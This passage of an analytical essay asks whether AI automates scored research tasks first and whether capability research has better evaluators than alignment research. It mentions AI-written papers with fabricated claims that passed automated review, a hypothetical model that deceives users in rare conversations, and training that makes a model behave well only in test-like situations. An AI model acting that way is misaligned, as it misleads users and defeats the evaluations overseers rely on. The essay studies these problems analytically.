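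Scored tasks also tend to have other advantages. Writing a GPU kernel is entirely digital, AI can learn from plenty of public code, and a faster kernel saves money. Choosing a research direction depends on unpublished experience and may take years to show results. AI could automate kernel writing earlier for any of these reasons.

A better test would give the same agents the same problem and budget, with and without access to the score. Earlier experiments have run similar tests on small parts of the process. In the search for formulas that approximate derivatives, for example, full feedback on earlier attempts more than tripled the share of acceptable proposals. That supports the run-time mechanism, but it doesn't show how evaluators affect the order in which whole research tasks are automated.

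There are counterexamples in both directions. Some tasks with good evaluators have been hard to automate, including the NanoGPT improvements. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that on AI research tasks, agents of 2024 and 2025 beat human experts when time was short but lost when both had longer, even though the tasks had good evaluators. Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026) summarises a talk in which Roberta Raileanu of Google DeepMind said that current agents can improve a GPU kernel or fine-tune a model but don't reliably make conceptual leaps, and that they level off on long projects where people keep making progress.

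But AI has also taken on work that nobody can score well, including writing research ideas, reviews and whole papers. Much of this automation has achieved quantity more than quality, since human reviewers have found fabricated or unsupported claims in AI-written manuscripts that had passed automated review.

Experiment design is a more serious counterexample. The agents in *Athanor* and the weak-to-strong study designed experiments well enough to reach the goal, with a score for the final result but none for the individual experiments. The forecast works better for whole projects than for their separate steps, because AI may learn to do the unscored steps of a project that ends in a measurable result. Choosing the goal is different because it comes before there is anything to score.

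On this evidence, having an evaluator is a useful but not dominant predictor. It helps explain why agents can work alone on post-training for four days but still depend on people to set the goal. It doesn't explain the rise in MLE-bench scores, because the type of evaluator stayed the same while the models and the systems around them improved.

### Does capability research have better evaluators than alignment research?

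If research tasks with evaluators are automated first, AI could speed up work on making models more capable before it speeds up work on making them safe. Capability researchers can measure whether a model solves more problems or trains faster, but alignment researchers also need to know how a model will behave in situations that are rare, new or too dangerous to test.

Rare failures are hard to score even when everyone agrees on what counts as one. Suppose a model deceives its user in one conversation out of 100,000. A test of 1,000 conversations would have a 99% chance of containing no deceptions, but a million real conversations would contain about ten. An agent trying to improve the test score would usually get no signal.

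One reply is that much alignment research can be scored, as the two Anthropic studies show. Wen and colleagues add that automating the well-defined part would free researchers for vaguer problems that need human judgement. They also argue that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would help with tasks that have no objective score, because a strong model could then learn from imperfect supervision. Their own method did not improve a production model, which suggests that such a solution is still some way off.

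Another reply is that capability research also has parts that no evaluator scores. Google's October report supports this, since automating some components had not noticeably sped up the overall research process. If progress in both fields is limited by how quickly people can choose goals and interpret results, the difference between them may be smaller than it appears from their benchmarks.

These replies weaken the concern but don't remove it. Anthropic acknowledges that its ten failures were narrow, that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that it didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting.

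Designing those evaluations is harder than designing most capability tests because the errors are harder to notice afterwards. Programmers will soon notice if a training method improves a model's score on a coding benchmark without making it better at their work. But if a method teaches a model to behave well only in situations that resemble the tests, its behavior in ordinary use may look fine for a long time.
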